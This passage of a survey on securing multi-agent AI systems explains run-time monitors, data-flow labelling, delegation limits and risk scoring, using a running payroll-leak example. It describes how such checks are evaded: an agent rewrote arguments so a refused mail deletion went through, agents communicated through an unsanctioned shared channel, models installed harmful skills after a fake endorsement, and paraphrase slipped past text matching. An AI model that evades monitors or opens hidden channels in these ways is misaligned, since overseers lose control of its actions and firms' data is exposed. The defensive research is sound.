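A better study would follow the same combinations from the scanner to the running agent. The researchers would draw pairs at random from one registry, including pairs the scanner had not flagged. At least two people would judge each pair against all ten forbidden combinations, without seeing the scanner's output, any model's answer or each other's verdicts. This would give a rate per pair, a measure of human agreement and an estimate of how many dangerous pairs the scanner misses.

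Reading a sample of pairs would take time but is feasible. If about 18% of flagged pairs are valid, a random sample of about 230 would be enough to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. Unflagged pairs need a larger sample because there are so many of them. If reviewers read 300 and found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,645 pairs.

The researchers would then run the pairs in an isolated environment where the agent's only tools came from the installed skills. They would run each task with both skills, with each skill alone and with neither. The tasks would include ordinary requests, direct requests for the harm and requests during which the agent reads a planted instruction. They would record what the agents did, not what they wrote, and repeat every run on several models. The most useful result would be how much more often harm occurs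 with both skills than with either one alone, because only that difference measures the effect of combining them.

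## Which combined paths escape run-time limits

A combination of tools that looks dangerous does no harm if something blocks it at run time. But run-time checks examine different things, so one check can miss a path that another blocks.

### Two agents and a salary ledger

Ana assigns two agents to tell her firm's suppliers when they will be paid. Agent A may read the salary ledger and send messages to agent B. Agent B may email the addresses on the firm's supplier list but can't open the ledger. Ana issued both grants directly, both expire within the hour, and all their signatures are valid.

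Agent A reads the ledger and tells agent B that salaries of 84,000 go out on the 28th, so the firm can pay suppliers from the 5th. B then emails a paper supplier that its invoice will be paid on the 5th because the firm has to cover salaries of 84,000 first. The email reveals the firm's payroll total to the supplier, although no attacker was involved and neither agent exceeded its permissions.

| Check | What it examines | Result for B's email |
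|---|---|---|
| Grant check | whether B's grant covers the action and the signatures are valid | allowed |
| Single-call check | the tool and the recipient's address | allowed |
| Event-graph rule on untrusted and secret content | whether the email may reflect outside text and may carry a secret | allowed |
| Event-graph rule on secret content alone | whether the email may carry a secret | denied |
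| Later audit | the recorded inputs and grants behind the email | leak found after the supplier has the figure |

The grant check compares each action with the permissions of the agent that performs it. Neither grant limits where ledger data may go, so the check has no rule to apply to the email's contents. A single-call check finds that the tool and the address are both permitted. It could also search the text for "84,000", but it would miss the figure if B had written "a little over 80,000".

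The event graph does connect the ledger to the email, through A's message. But the leak rule that Palumbo and colleagues published for FORGE denies an email only if it is both secret and tainted, and this job involved no untrusted text. The firm could add a stricter rule:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule stops the leak, but it would also stop an email that gives only the payment date, which is the one thing Ana wanted suppliers to know. The date has the secret label too because A worked it out from the ledger.

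Narrower grants would not have helped. The leak needs three permissions: A can read the ledger, A can message B, and B can email the supplier. Even if Ana limited A to one page of the ledger and B to one email, the payroll total could still get out. Attenuation would not have helped either. Ana is allowed to read the ledger and email suppliers, so each agent's grant lies within her permissions, and the subset test doesn't cover what two grants allow together.

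A has no permission to send mail, but its authority includes giving salary data to a supplier because it can get B to act. So limiting permissions doesn't by itself limit authority. To break the path, the firm has to remove one of the three permissions or control what passes between the agents.

### What a requester may cause

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defends delegation by redefining the limits to cover what a requester is entitled to cause, which can differ from what the requester may do directly. For example, a customer who pays online can't operate the bank's transfer system but is entitled to cause a transfer through a payment service.

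In this model, a request starts with a set of privileges C₀, which the requester selects from everything they are entitled to cause. Privileges left out of C₀ don't apply to that request. Each later step i has its own set Cᵢ and must meet two conditions. It must have evidence that the previous step caused it, and it must obey attenuation:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Therefore, no step can use a privilege missing from C₀. In Hardy's compiler example, the model treats two writes to the same directory differently. The compiler writes usage statistics on its own behalf, so that write starts a new chain under the compiler's own authority. The user's request caused the write to the billing file. The model rejects that write because the user had no right to cause it, even though the compiler holds a licence for the directory.

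Gallo also proves that a system can't have all of the following properties at once:

- It decides whether to allow an action without considering which request caused it.
- Its agents may hold permissions of their own besides those that come with a request.
- No request can cause an action that the requester had no right to cause.

Suppose a request carries no right to email suppliers, but the agent handling it has that right for other work. If the request leads the agent to email a supplier, a system that ignores what caused the email will allow it because the agent has permission. Agents usually need some permissions of their own, so Gallo would have the system check the cause.

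Whether this handles the ledger scenario depends on what Ana's request contains.

| What Ana's request entitles the agents to cause | Result for B's email |
|---|---|
| reading the ledger | refused |
| reading the ledger and emailing suppliers | allowed, including the payroll total |
| reading the ledger and sending suppliers only payment dates | refused only if the system can tell that the email contains something else |

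The first case improves on the grant check. If Ana had asked only for a salary summary and A had messaged B anyway, B could not have emailed suppliers on its own permission alone. But Ana did ask for emails to suppliers, so her job falls under the second case, which allows the leak.

The third case describes what she meant. Enforcing it requires detecting that this particular email discloses ledger data. Gallo's model can translate between different systems' terms for their operations, but it assumes the translation is supplied. The model passes on authority but not information labels, so it would need a separate system to track the data.

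The model also covers only a single line of steps, so it does not yet describe an agent that combines messages from two requests. Another problem is that an agent might treat an action that a request caused as its own. If B put the payroll total in its regular supplier newsletter, B could start a new chain with its own permissions and escape the limits on Ana's request. Gallo leaves it to the enforcement system to detect this and to produce the evidence that connects the steps.

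### Checking the grant and the origin of the data

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checks both whether someone authorised an action and where its data came from. In one example, an agent following a maintenance guide copies a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is the server's credential, which outsiders can now read.

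AGATE runs just before the host program, the software around the model, carries out a tool call. Its first check looks for a grant in the operator's settings or a real approval from the host program. An approval covers one exact set of arguments and by default lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses. Writing "Ana has approved this" in a document can't create a grant.

For the second check, AGATE records the paths of files the agent has read, along with fingerprints of short stretches of their text. When a call would send material outside the firm's declared boundaries, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with these records. If B copied a whole line of the ledger into its email, the check could match the text and refuse to send it, but it would find no matching text if B only wrote that wages would use up most of the month's cash.

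Zhang and colleagues assembled 153 records of attacks that they or others had tried on agents. The records include attacks that agents carried out and attacks they refused, so 153 is not the number that succeeded or the number that AGATE stopped. Some of the attacks involve only one step. In tests without AGATE, agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the text openly described it, and in 23 of 52 when routine wording hid it. The two sets used different tasks and scoring methods, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

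The researchers then ran AGATE on 12 scenarios that used business tools, such as those for issuing refunds and cleaning mailboxes, and varied how many tools the operator had declared as allowed.

| Tools declared | All denials | No valid authorization | Data or path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 28 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needs | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| None | 19 | 11 | 8 |

When the list of allowed tools is long, the data check has to provide most of the protection. One scenario can produce several refusals, so these refusal counts don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented.

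In a separate comparison, the target tool call appeared in all 12 scenarios on a platform where AGATE only recorded its findings, but in two of 12 on a platform where it could block calls. The platforms also differed in other ways, so AGATE may not account for the whole gap. One of the two calls was part of the legitimate task. In the other case, AGATE refused a permanent deletion of mail, but the agent rewrote the arguments and the new call went through because it no longer matched the recorded text.

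The data check can miss a leak that changes the wording, and it also interfered with harmless work. AGATE refused eight calls across six of 11 ordinary file-processing tasks. Five refusals came from legitimate reuse of a file's contents, two came from files that merely had matching names, and one correctly applied the configured rule. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many of the six tasks failed as a result.

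### Why taint spreads

AGATE matches text instead of following every possible influence, which would soon label almost everything. Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of its context a model used, so the usual cautious rule is to give the output every label that any input had. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this rule and calls the result label explosion, where labels spread so widely that they are no longer useful for telling data apart.

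When an agent keeps everything it reads, the secret label can quickly cover most of a run. If one of 20 tool calls, at a random position, reads the ledger, that call and all later ones have the label, which is 10.5 calls on average. With four ledger reads at random positions, the average rises to 16.8 calls, or 84% of the run.

Splitting the work among several agents helps, because an agent that never receives anything derived from the ledger stays unlabelled. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated different arrangements of agents, without running any language models, and measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran with one.

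Five agents that could all message one another did as well as an ideal arrangement in which each result goes straight to the agent that needs it. When every message had to pass through a central agent, the share was about five percentage points higher in tasks with four sensitive calls out of 20. The central agent picks up the label from one message and passes it on with the next. Direct connections avoid this, but there are more of them to monitor, with ten for five agents and 190 for 20.

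Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the spread in every arrangement. But no design removed it, because some tasks need sensitive data to move between agents. For example, Ana has already given the ledger to only one agent, but B still needs a payment date from A.

Researchers have proposed several narrower ways to track data, each with drawbacks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method that finds the messages that influenced a reply and has the model rewrite the reply from those messages alone, so the new reply needs only their labels. This requires extra analysis and a second reply, and B's email would still have the secret label because the payment date depends on the ledger.

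Another option is to track only content that reappears in the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes this explicit taint from implicit taint, where content affects a decision without appearing in the result. For example, A might see in the ledger that wages are unusually high and tell B to ask a supplier for more time to pay. A search for copied text would miss this because B's email contains no salary figure, but the supplier could still guess that money is short.

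*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but adds a call to a second model, separate from the agent. This model sees the sensitive records and the proposed message and judges whether the message reveals anything from the records, even in paraphrase. It might let B send the date but block the payroll total, as Ana wants. The firm would have to pay for the extra model call and accept that the second model can be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also warn that attackers can target such checks with instructions planted in the text the models read.

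The last option is for a person to write down what may be released. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels stay with messages and stored data as they move between agents until an explicit rule clears them. A model's explanation can't clear a label. Ana's firm could write a rule that releases only a payment date in a fixed format. This is probably the safest choice for a job the firm repeats every month, but someone has to write a rule for every kind of information the agents need to share.

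### Messages that claim authority

A could also tell B that Ana has approved sharing the figures. B might believe this, and might find it more convincing if it arrived by a different route or with a signature. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities with simulated tasks such as paying an expense claim. The agent that could make the payment received a message that the expense was approved, but could not see whether this was true.

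The researchers first varied the route while keeping the final message identical. They counted an effect as large if it was at least ten percentage points and its 95% interval excluded zero. None of the 27 comparisons across four models showed a large effect. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, ten of 27 comparisons showed large effects, but no effect appeared in three models. Under one signing policy, for example, changing the route reduced wrongly completed actions by 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but raised them by 6.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

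The route therefore seems to matter less than what happens to the message on the way. To understand the ledger leak, an auditor should compare what A wrote with what B received, especially if other agents relayed the message. The tests don't rule out smaller effects of the route, and the second set changed the route and the wording together.

Signs of authority also affected the models, though not consistently. In an earlier set of tasks, authenticated delegation made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the protected action 33.3 to 41.7 percentage points more often when the claim was false, with a similar rise when it was true. The signature could not help the model tell true claims from false ones, because the message was the same in both cases. In another experiment, evidence of the sender's identity lowered Nemotron 3 Super's rate of acting on false claims from 50% to zero.

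Zhu and colleagues also gave the models invalid proofs of approval and put a gate in front of the payment tool.

| Model | Requested the action | Action took effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The last column follows from the design, because the gate rejects every invalid proof. A valid proof can still support a false claim. To get a false claim approved, an attacker needs to compromise one signer if one signature is enough, or two if the rule requires two of three. In a test with Llama, false claims led to an action every time the attacker controlled enough signers and never otherwise. Llama was the only model that passed the pilot checks for this test, and those checks partly selected for the expected behaviour.

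In Ana's case, a gate could check that she had signed an approval for emails to suppliers, but her signature would not show whether she would have approved this email.

### Arguments that frameworks don't check by default

A gate like the one in Zhu and colleagues' tests works only if every relevant action passes through it before taking effect, which security engineers call complete mediation. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether popular agent software provides such a gate. He read the public code of LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit (which lets agents use the payment company Stripe) and traced what happens after a model requests a tool.

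LangGraph looks up the requested name among the tools the developer supplied, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. An attacker's account number has the same form as the firm's own, so it passes that check. LlamaIndex also looks up the name and gives the tool the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit limits which operations the agent may use and relies on a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards the amount and customer the model chose.

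By default, none of the three checks whether the particular values are allowed. Developers can add that check themselves, but Mellafe Zuvic finds that a developer who connects a powerful tool and changes nothing else is relying on the model to choose permitted values. He doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in the products, and he could not examine the code on Stripe's servers.

To demonstrate this, he wrote a fixed model reply that requested changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock system. His own gate, ScopeGate, refused the same request because the account wasn't on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also requires the tool to be on its list and payments to stay below a ceiling, and it refuses any request that causes an error. The model must have no influence over these lists, because otherwise an instruction that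 can change a request could also change the lists.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that received the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten harmless requests in a small control test. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value for invalid results, because checking whether this value exceeds a ceiling always returns false. The success figures apply only to attacks that one developer thought to test.

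Checking arguments would stop B from emailing an address outside the supplier list. It would not stop the leak in Ana's job, because the recipient is approved and no operator can list every acceptable email text in advance.

### Shared files, memory and undeclared channels

The event graph could connect A's ledger to B's email because A sent B a recorded message. If A had instead saved its notes in a shared folder and the monitor had not recorded B reading them, the email would have had no secret label, and even the strictest rule would have allowed it.

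*How ReBAC can Limit the Blast Radius of Agent Composition Flaws*, a blog post with a scripted demonstration, works through such a case. A customer-support agent asks a second agent to investigate a refund. The second agent looks up the customer's record and writes its findings, including the customer's personal details, to a shared store. The support agent reads the findings and includes some of them in its reply to the attacker who requested the refund. A role check allows every step because support agents may read from the store.

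The post replaces the role check with a check on tasks. The support agent's task may read its own results but not those of the investigation, so the read fails at the shared store and the details never reach the reply. But a parent task often needs something back, as B needs a date. The post therefore recommends labelling sensitive data when an agent writes it, producing redacted summaries for other tasks and filtering the final reply.

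Memory is harder to cover because software often rewrites it. When a conversation grows too long, the program around the model may replace old messages with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a summary that loses its labels makes every later check ineffective. They add that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of its sources, one untrusted message can make all of it untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

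Memory shared between agents has the same problem as a shared folder. Palumbo and colleagues found that it let agents in OpenClaw pass private information across a boundary, and they had to write rules for shared memory before FORGE could block the leaks.

Developers may not think to list some obscure channels. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that abandoned a line of work and returned to an earlier point. The discarded text was no longer in the request to the model, but the server still held some of the model's internal calculations, and these changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. A log of messages and tool calls would not show the cause. Agents can also find channels on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face communicated through an unsanctioned shared channel. Gregory and colleagues cite this incident in arguing for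 stronger controls on what agents share.

A monitor can also check what B sends to an outside service, such as a supplier or a bank's agent, but not what the recipient does with it. Even on the firm's own machines, a tool may start something that continues after the tool returns its result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, an effect appeared about 25 seconds after the tool finished, and the log contained no event for it.

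Closing one channel may also move attacks to another. After Zhang and colleagues restricted command execution in one deployment, the number of attacks that succeeded by reading files rose from three to eight. They did not compare the same attacks before and after, so the restriction may not have caused the whole increase.

Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels as an unsolved problem for their own design. Zhang and colleagues say that their tests don't establish complete mediation, and they recommend also isolating the machine that AGATE runs on. If the operating system blocks all network access except through the monitored mail tool, a firm doesn't have to identify every other way that B could contact a supplier. Isolation doesn't help with the email that Ana asked for, because it has to leave the firm.

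## Whether combined risk can be given a number

A firm that can't block every risky path has to decide which ones to deal with first. A list of possible paths is little help, because it doesn't distinguish paths the agent follows every day from those it will probably never take. Some researchers therefore want to score each path by how likely it is to cause harm. Others argue that an audit should establish only whether a forbidden outcome is possible.

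### The risk of a single path

Xie and colleagues define the risk of a path through an agent's skills as:

r = a × q

Here, a is the probability that the agent follows the path in a given task, and q is the probability that following the path ends in a harmful state. Suppose Ana's agent reads the ledger and then sends mail in 20% of its tasks, and in 1% of those tasks it sends salary data to a stranger. Then r = 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or an average of one leak per 500 tasks.

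The score leaves out the size of the harm. A path that leaks one lunch receipt has the same score as an equally likely path that leaks the whole ledger. To rank them by expected loss, the firm would have to multiply r by the cost of each leak. If leaking the ledger would cost 100,000, the expected loss in this example is 200 per job.

Splitting the risk into two terms helps show which one a safeguard reduces. The firm can lower a by removing the mail tool from jobs that don't need it, and lower q by restricting the recipients.

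Xie and colleagues measured rates of this kind in a simulated environment. One test had 150 cases, each with two skills. The first skill could only find a target, such as a file or an account, and the second could change things. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on the target that the first had found. Across nine models, this happened in 33.6% of trials with both skills, and in at most 1.4% with only one.

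When the request told the agent to use both skills, the rate rose only slightly, to 35.9%. Ordinary requests apparently led agents to take the path almost as often as an explicit instruction did. The test is therefore more informative about q than about a, because many everyday tasks need only one of the skills.

In another test, a skill that appeared to review security endorsed a harmful skill, and the agent then decided whether to install the harmful one. Without the endorsement, four of the five models never installed it, and the fifth, Gemini, installed it in 5.5% of trials. The table shows the models that took both tests.

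| Model | Harm with two skills | Harmful installation after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result in the first test but tied for the worst in the second, so a rate measured on one task can't be applied to another, as was also true in SkillReact's trials.

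### From one path to many

Xie and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that at least one of N paths causes harm, where r̄ is the average risk of a path:

R = 1 − (1 − r̄)^N

Ana's five tools allow 20 ordered pairs, and 15 tools would allow 210. If each pair had a risk of 0.1%, the formula would give a combined risk of about 2% for five tools and 19% for 15.

The researchers call this formula an approximation and don't claim that real failures are independent. It is exact for N independent paths with equal risks, but can be far off otherwise. With 210 paths, the chance of harm is 0.1% if a single letter sets off either all of them or none, and 21% if no two can ever cause harm in the same job.

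Using the average risk can give the wrong answer even when the paths are independent. Suppose one path out of ten has a risk of 50% and the others have none. The average is 5%, so the formula gives a combined risk of about 40%, but the true combined risk is 50%.

### When steps share a cause

Dependence matters even more when harm requires several steps. Suppose a leak happens only if Ana's agent opens the ledger without needing it, attaches the whole file and sends it to a new address. In tests, each of these steps happens in 10% of jobs. If the steps are independent, all three happen in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of jobs. But if a planted instruction causes all three whenever it appears, and nothing else causes any of them, the leak happens in 10% of jobs, a hundred times as often.

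| How the three steps are related | All three happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 0% | 30% |
| Independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| One cause triggers all three | 10% | 10% |

If the auditor knows only the individual probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the following limits hold for any kind of dependence. They are known as Fréchet bounds:

- max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)
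- max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

When steps share a cause, the combined risk is highest if harm requires every step and lowest if any one step is enough. An auditor therefore can't get a cautious estimate simply by assuming that all the steps are strongly related.

Dependence can also change which path the firm fixes first. If the auditor multiplies the three probabilities in the three-step path, a path with one step at 5% looks much worse. But if the three steps share a cause, the three-step path is twice as likely to cause harm as the one-step path.

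Multiplying the rates is correct if each rate already takes the earlier steps into account. The error comes from multiplying rates measured separately. With the planted instruction, the first step has a probability of 10%, and the second and third each have a probability of 100% once the first has happened. Xie and colleagues also define q conditionally, as the chance of harm given that the agent has followed the path.

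### A safe bound for a recorded run

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies such bounds to the kind of monitor FORGE provides. FORGE's rules treat a message as either secret or not, but a firm may have only a classifier's estimate. If the classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing a secret and another a 25% chance, a 50% cut-off clears both, yet the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70%.

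In the paper's main example, an agent uses a tool to redact sensitive data from file A, combines the redacted file with file B, and sends the result to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive.

| Step | If independent | Worst case |
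|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data from A remains | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| The combined file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.30 |

A firm that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block this file if it used the worst case, but would send it if it assumed independence. The two estimates can differ by much more. If an agent runs a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a combined failure rate of 1%. But a tool that misses a name the first time may well miss it again, so the combined rate could still be 10%.

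To find the worst case exactly, the researchers consider every combination of facts being true or false. The example has six facts, including those about intermediate files, so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A solver assigns each combination a probability, with zero for impossible ones, to make the risk of a leak as high as possible while matching the known rates. With 40 facts, there would be about a trillion combinations, far too many to check before every action.

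They therefore use a smaller calculation that records only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which takes 861 numbers for 40 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules, because any rule can be split into steps that depend on at most two facts. Every real distribution satisfies this calculation's conditions, but so do some sets of numbers that no real distribution could produce. The result can therefore be too high but never too low.

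The researchers tested the method on recorded runs of command-line and tool-using agents, leaving out runs too complex for the exact calculation. The table shows their results for the command-line runs with a risk limit of 50%.

| Method | Violations blocked | Blocked actions that were violations |
|---|---|---|
| Their bound | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier bounding tool | 100% | 97.9% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 70.2% | 100% |
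| A separate cut-off for each fact | 70.2% | 100% |

A violation here is an action whose exact worst-case risk exceeds the limit. The test used randomly generated input probabilities, so it measures how closely each method matches the worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent. The new method's 100% in the first column follows from the proof. The more useful findings are that it rarely blocked too much and averaged only about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds for the two kinds of agent.

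Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. In one variation, all the input files tended to be sensitive together. With a limit of 20%, only 60.6% of the actions the simulation blocked were violations, compared with 98.2% of those the new method blocked.

Worst-case bounds become less useful as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. An auditor who knows which files are related can tighten the bound, but without that knowledge the monitor may block everything.

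The method also assumes that attackers can't change the failure rates, but whoever wrote the letter in Ana's mailbox could raise the redaction tool's failure rate by choosing wording it is likely to miss. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest justifying the assumption by using tools that resist manipulation or by giving the tools only inputs from trusted sources, but they don't test either approach. The bound also applies only to the action the agent is attempting. It doesn't measure how often the agent will attempt that action, so it can't supply the a in Xie and colleagues' formula.

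### What a clean test can show

The 10% failure rate of the redaction tool has to come from tests. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend an upper limit called the Clopper-Pearson bound, which allows for the possibility that a small test was lucky. If N independent trials produce no failures, the limit at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/N)

With no failures in 81 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.6%. At that rate, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 81 trials, and an agent that did 1,000 jobs a month would leak about 36 times. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the firm would need almost 3,000 trials without a failure.

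The trials also have to be independent. If the firm ran 27 tasks three times each, and the agent behaved the same way each time it repeated a task, the 81 trials would contain only 27 independent results. The limit would then be 10.5%.

The results of even a long test apply only to the model, prompts and tools tested. Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm in 750 trials of Xie and colleagues' two-skill test, which would put the upper limit on its rate of harm at 0.4% if the trials were independent, but it installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials with an endorsement. Attackers can also keep changing their wording until one version works. If each new version had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

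The number of combinations is another obstacle. The 651 skills that Wang and colleagues paired up form 211,575 pairs but 45,770,725 groups of three, and running 81 trials on every group of three would take about 3.7 billion trials. A single firm with 15 skills would have only 455 groups of three and need 36,855 trials, but it would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model.

A scanner that only applies rules avoids most of this work. Three of SkillReact's ten forbidden combinations need three capabilities, but each contains a two-capability combination that is also on the list. For example, a dropper needs to contact servers, write files and start programs, and the last two already count as a persistent backdoor. If three skills together match any rule, one or two of them must already match one, so checking single skills and pairs finds every dangerous group of three under these rules.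 Measuring how often models misuse those groups would still require trials.

### Scoring permissions across several agents

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a score that depends only on how a firm has distributed permissions among its agents, so it needs no trials. The theory extends least privilege, the rule that each user or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Least autonomy also limits what agents can do through their influence on one another.

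The firm first arranges its resources in a tree, with the whole firm at depth 0, its divisions at depth 1, their departments at depth 2 and so on. The distance between actions on two different resources is:

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F is a number from 1 to 2 determined by the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource. With F = 1.75, the distance is 0.875 if the resources have only the firm in common, 0.219 if they are in the same division, and 0.055 if they are in the same department. Parisel calls this distance the blast radius.

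The next step is a graph of influence between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write to something that the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages. The largest distance between the permissions involved must also reach a threshold that the firm chooses. The auditor then adds to each agent's permissions those of every agent it can reach along the arrows. The design passes if it meets three conditions:

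- No agent's combined permissions contain two actions that are farther apart than a second limit.
- The firm has authorised every arrow.
- No agents can combine to get around an approval or cross a boundary that the firm wants to maintain.

For the leak to the paper supplier, the score depends on how the firm classifies the ledger and supplier mail, although the leak is equally possible either way. Agent A can read the ledger, agent B can email suppliers, and the two can exchange messages. If the firm lists the ledger under finance and supplier mail under operations, the distance is 0.875. That exceeds the limit of 0.5 in Parisel's worked example, so the design fails. If the firm lists both under finance, the distance is 0.219, and the design passes provided the firm has authorised the link and hasn't set a boundary between payroll and supplier mail.

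The score therefore measures how widely permissions are spread across an organisation. It doesn't measure how likely an agent is to misuse them, so 0.875 doesn't mean a probability of 87.5%. It also doesn't measure how damaging an operation is: the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, because both involve the same resource. Parisel leaves a scale for the severity of operations, the choice of limits and the accuracy of the results to future work.

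In one of Parisel's examples, an agent requests a release and also writes the evidence that a second agent reads before approving it. Both agents are well within the distance limit, but the yes-or-no rule about approvals detects the problem. However, the rule follows only arrows that reach the threshold, which is 0.219 in the example. If the firm raised the threshold to 0.25, the arrow would disappear and the audit would miss the problem.

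### Approvals that add up

A score also goes out of date as the firm approves new tools and permissions. *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (Campbell, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed and reports no experiment, describes "composition drift", in which an agent's tools, data, permissions and sub-agents depart from the terms on which the agent was approved. This can happen even if someone approved every change.

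Campbell distinguishes two kinds of drift. In the first, an agent runs a tool that nobody approved, and checking the list of approved tools will reveal it. In the second, every component is approved, but the combination allows something that the firm's policy forbids. Let B be the approved components, reach(B) everything they can do together, and P what the policy allows. The second kind of drift has occurred when every individual grant was within P but reach(B) is not.

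In Campbell's example, an agent is allowed to analyse one dataset. The firm then lets it create temporary stores for that dataset, read a second, more sensitive dataset, and delegate work to a sub-agent. The agent ends up copying the second dataset into a permanent store that the sub-agent can search. In a contrasting example, the firm approves another summarising tool, a higher limit on how often the agent may report, and a formatting tool. Each agent gets three changes, so counting them doesn't show that only the first agent can do something forbidden.

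The first example depends on the firm failing to enforce its own terms. The firm approved only temporary stores, and only for the first dataset, so enforcing those terms would have prevented the agent from making a permanent copy of the second. The two agents that leaked Ana's payroll total are a clearer example. The firm could have approved A's access to the ledger in March, the messages between A and B in April, and B's supplier mail in May. The leak would then become possible in May, even if the firm enforced every grant exactly.

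Test results go out of date in the same way. If the firm had run 81 clean trials in April, those trials would not have included supplier mail, so their 3.6% limit would not apply to the agents the firm was using in May.

### Certifying that an outcome is blocked

Campbell deliberately does not score drift. The approved components either can or cannot do something the policy forbids, and people can rank the violations afterwards. On this view, an auditor should list the forbidden outcomes and certify that the system blocks them whatever the model does.

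*Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes which combinations such a certificate has to cover. If two skills are safe together, each must also be safe alone, because the pair can do everything that either skill can. The reverse doesn't hold, so an auditor who has cleared both skills individually still has to examine what they can do only in combination, where any remaining danger must lie.

For Ana's supplier emails, the forbidden outcome is a supplier receiving ledger data other than the payment date. If the firm limits B's messages to a payment date in a fixed format, and B has no other way to contact suppliers, the payroll total can't reach them through B. The firm can establish this without knowing how often A mentions salaries or whether the agents' mistakes share a cause.

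Campbell's analysis implies that the certificate can still be wrong if the policy omits something the firm meant to forbid, if the auditor can't see a component or channel, or if the calculation misses a path or relies on a safeguard that doesn't work. The two approaches therefore need different evidence.

| Subject | To estimate the risk | To certify a block |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | how often real tasks lead the agent along each one | every tool, agent and channel that could form one |
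| Harm | how often each path causes harm, with and without an attacker, and at what cost | an exact description of each forbidden outcome |
| Safeguards | their failure rates, and which failures share a cause | evidence that they cover every route to the outcome |
| Changes | new trials after a change of model, prompt or tool | a new check after a change of tool, permission or policy |

If the firm replaces its model, the old trials no longer apply, but a certificate that already assumed the worst about the model remains valid as long as nothing else has changed. However, certification may require the firm to give up useful work. For example, B could no longer answer a supplier's question about a disputed invoice, because the answer wouldn't fit the fixed format.

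If the firm lets B write freely and relies on a second model to check each email, it can't certify that the payroll total will never leak. It can test the second model and estimate an upper limit on its error rate, but that limit will hold only for emails like those in the test.
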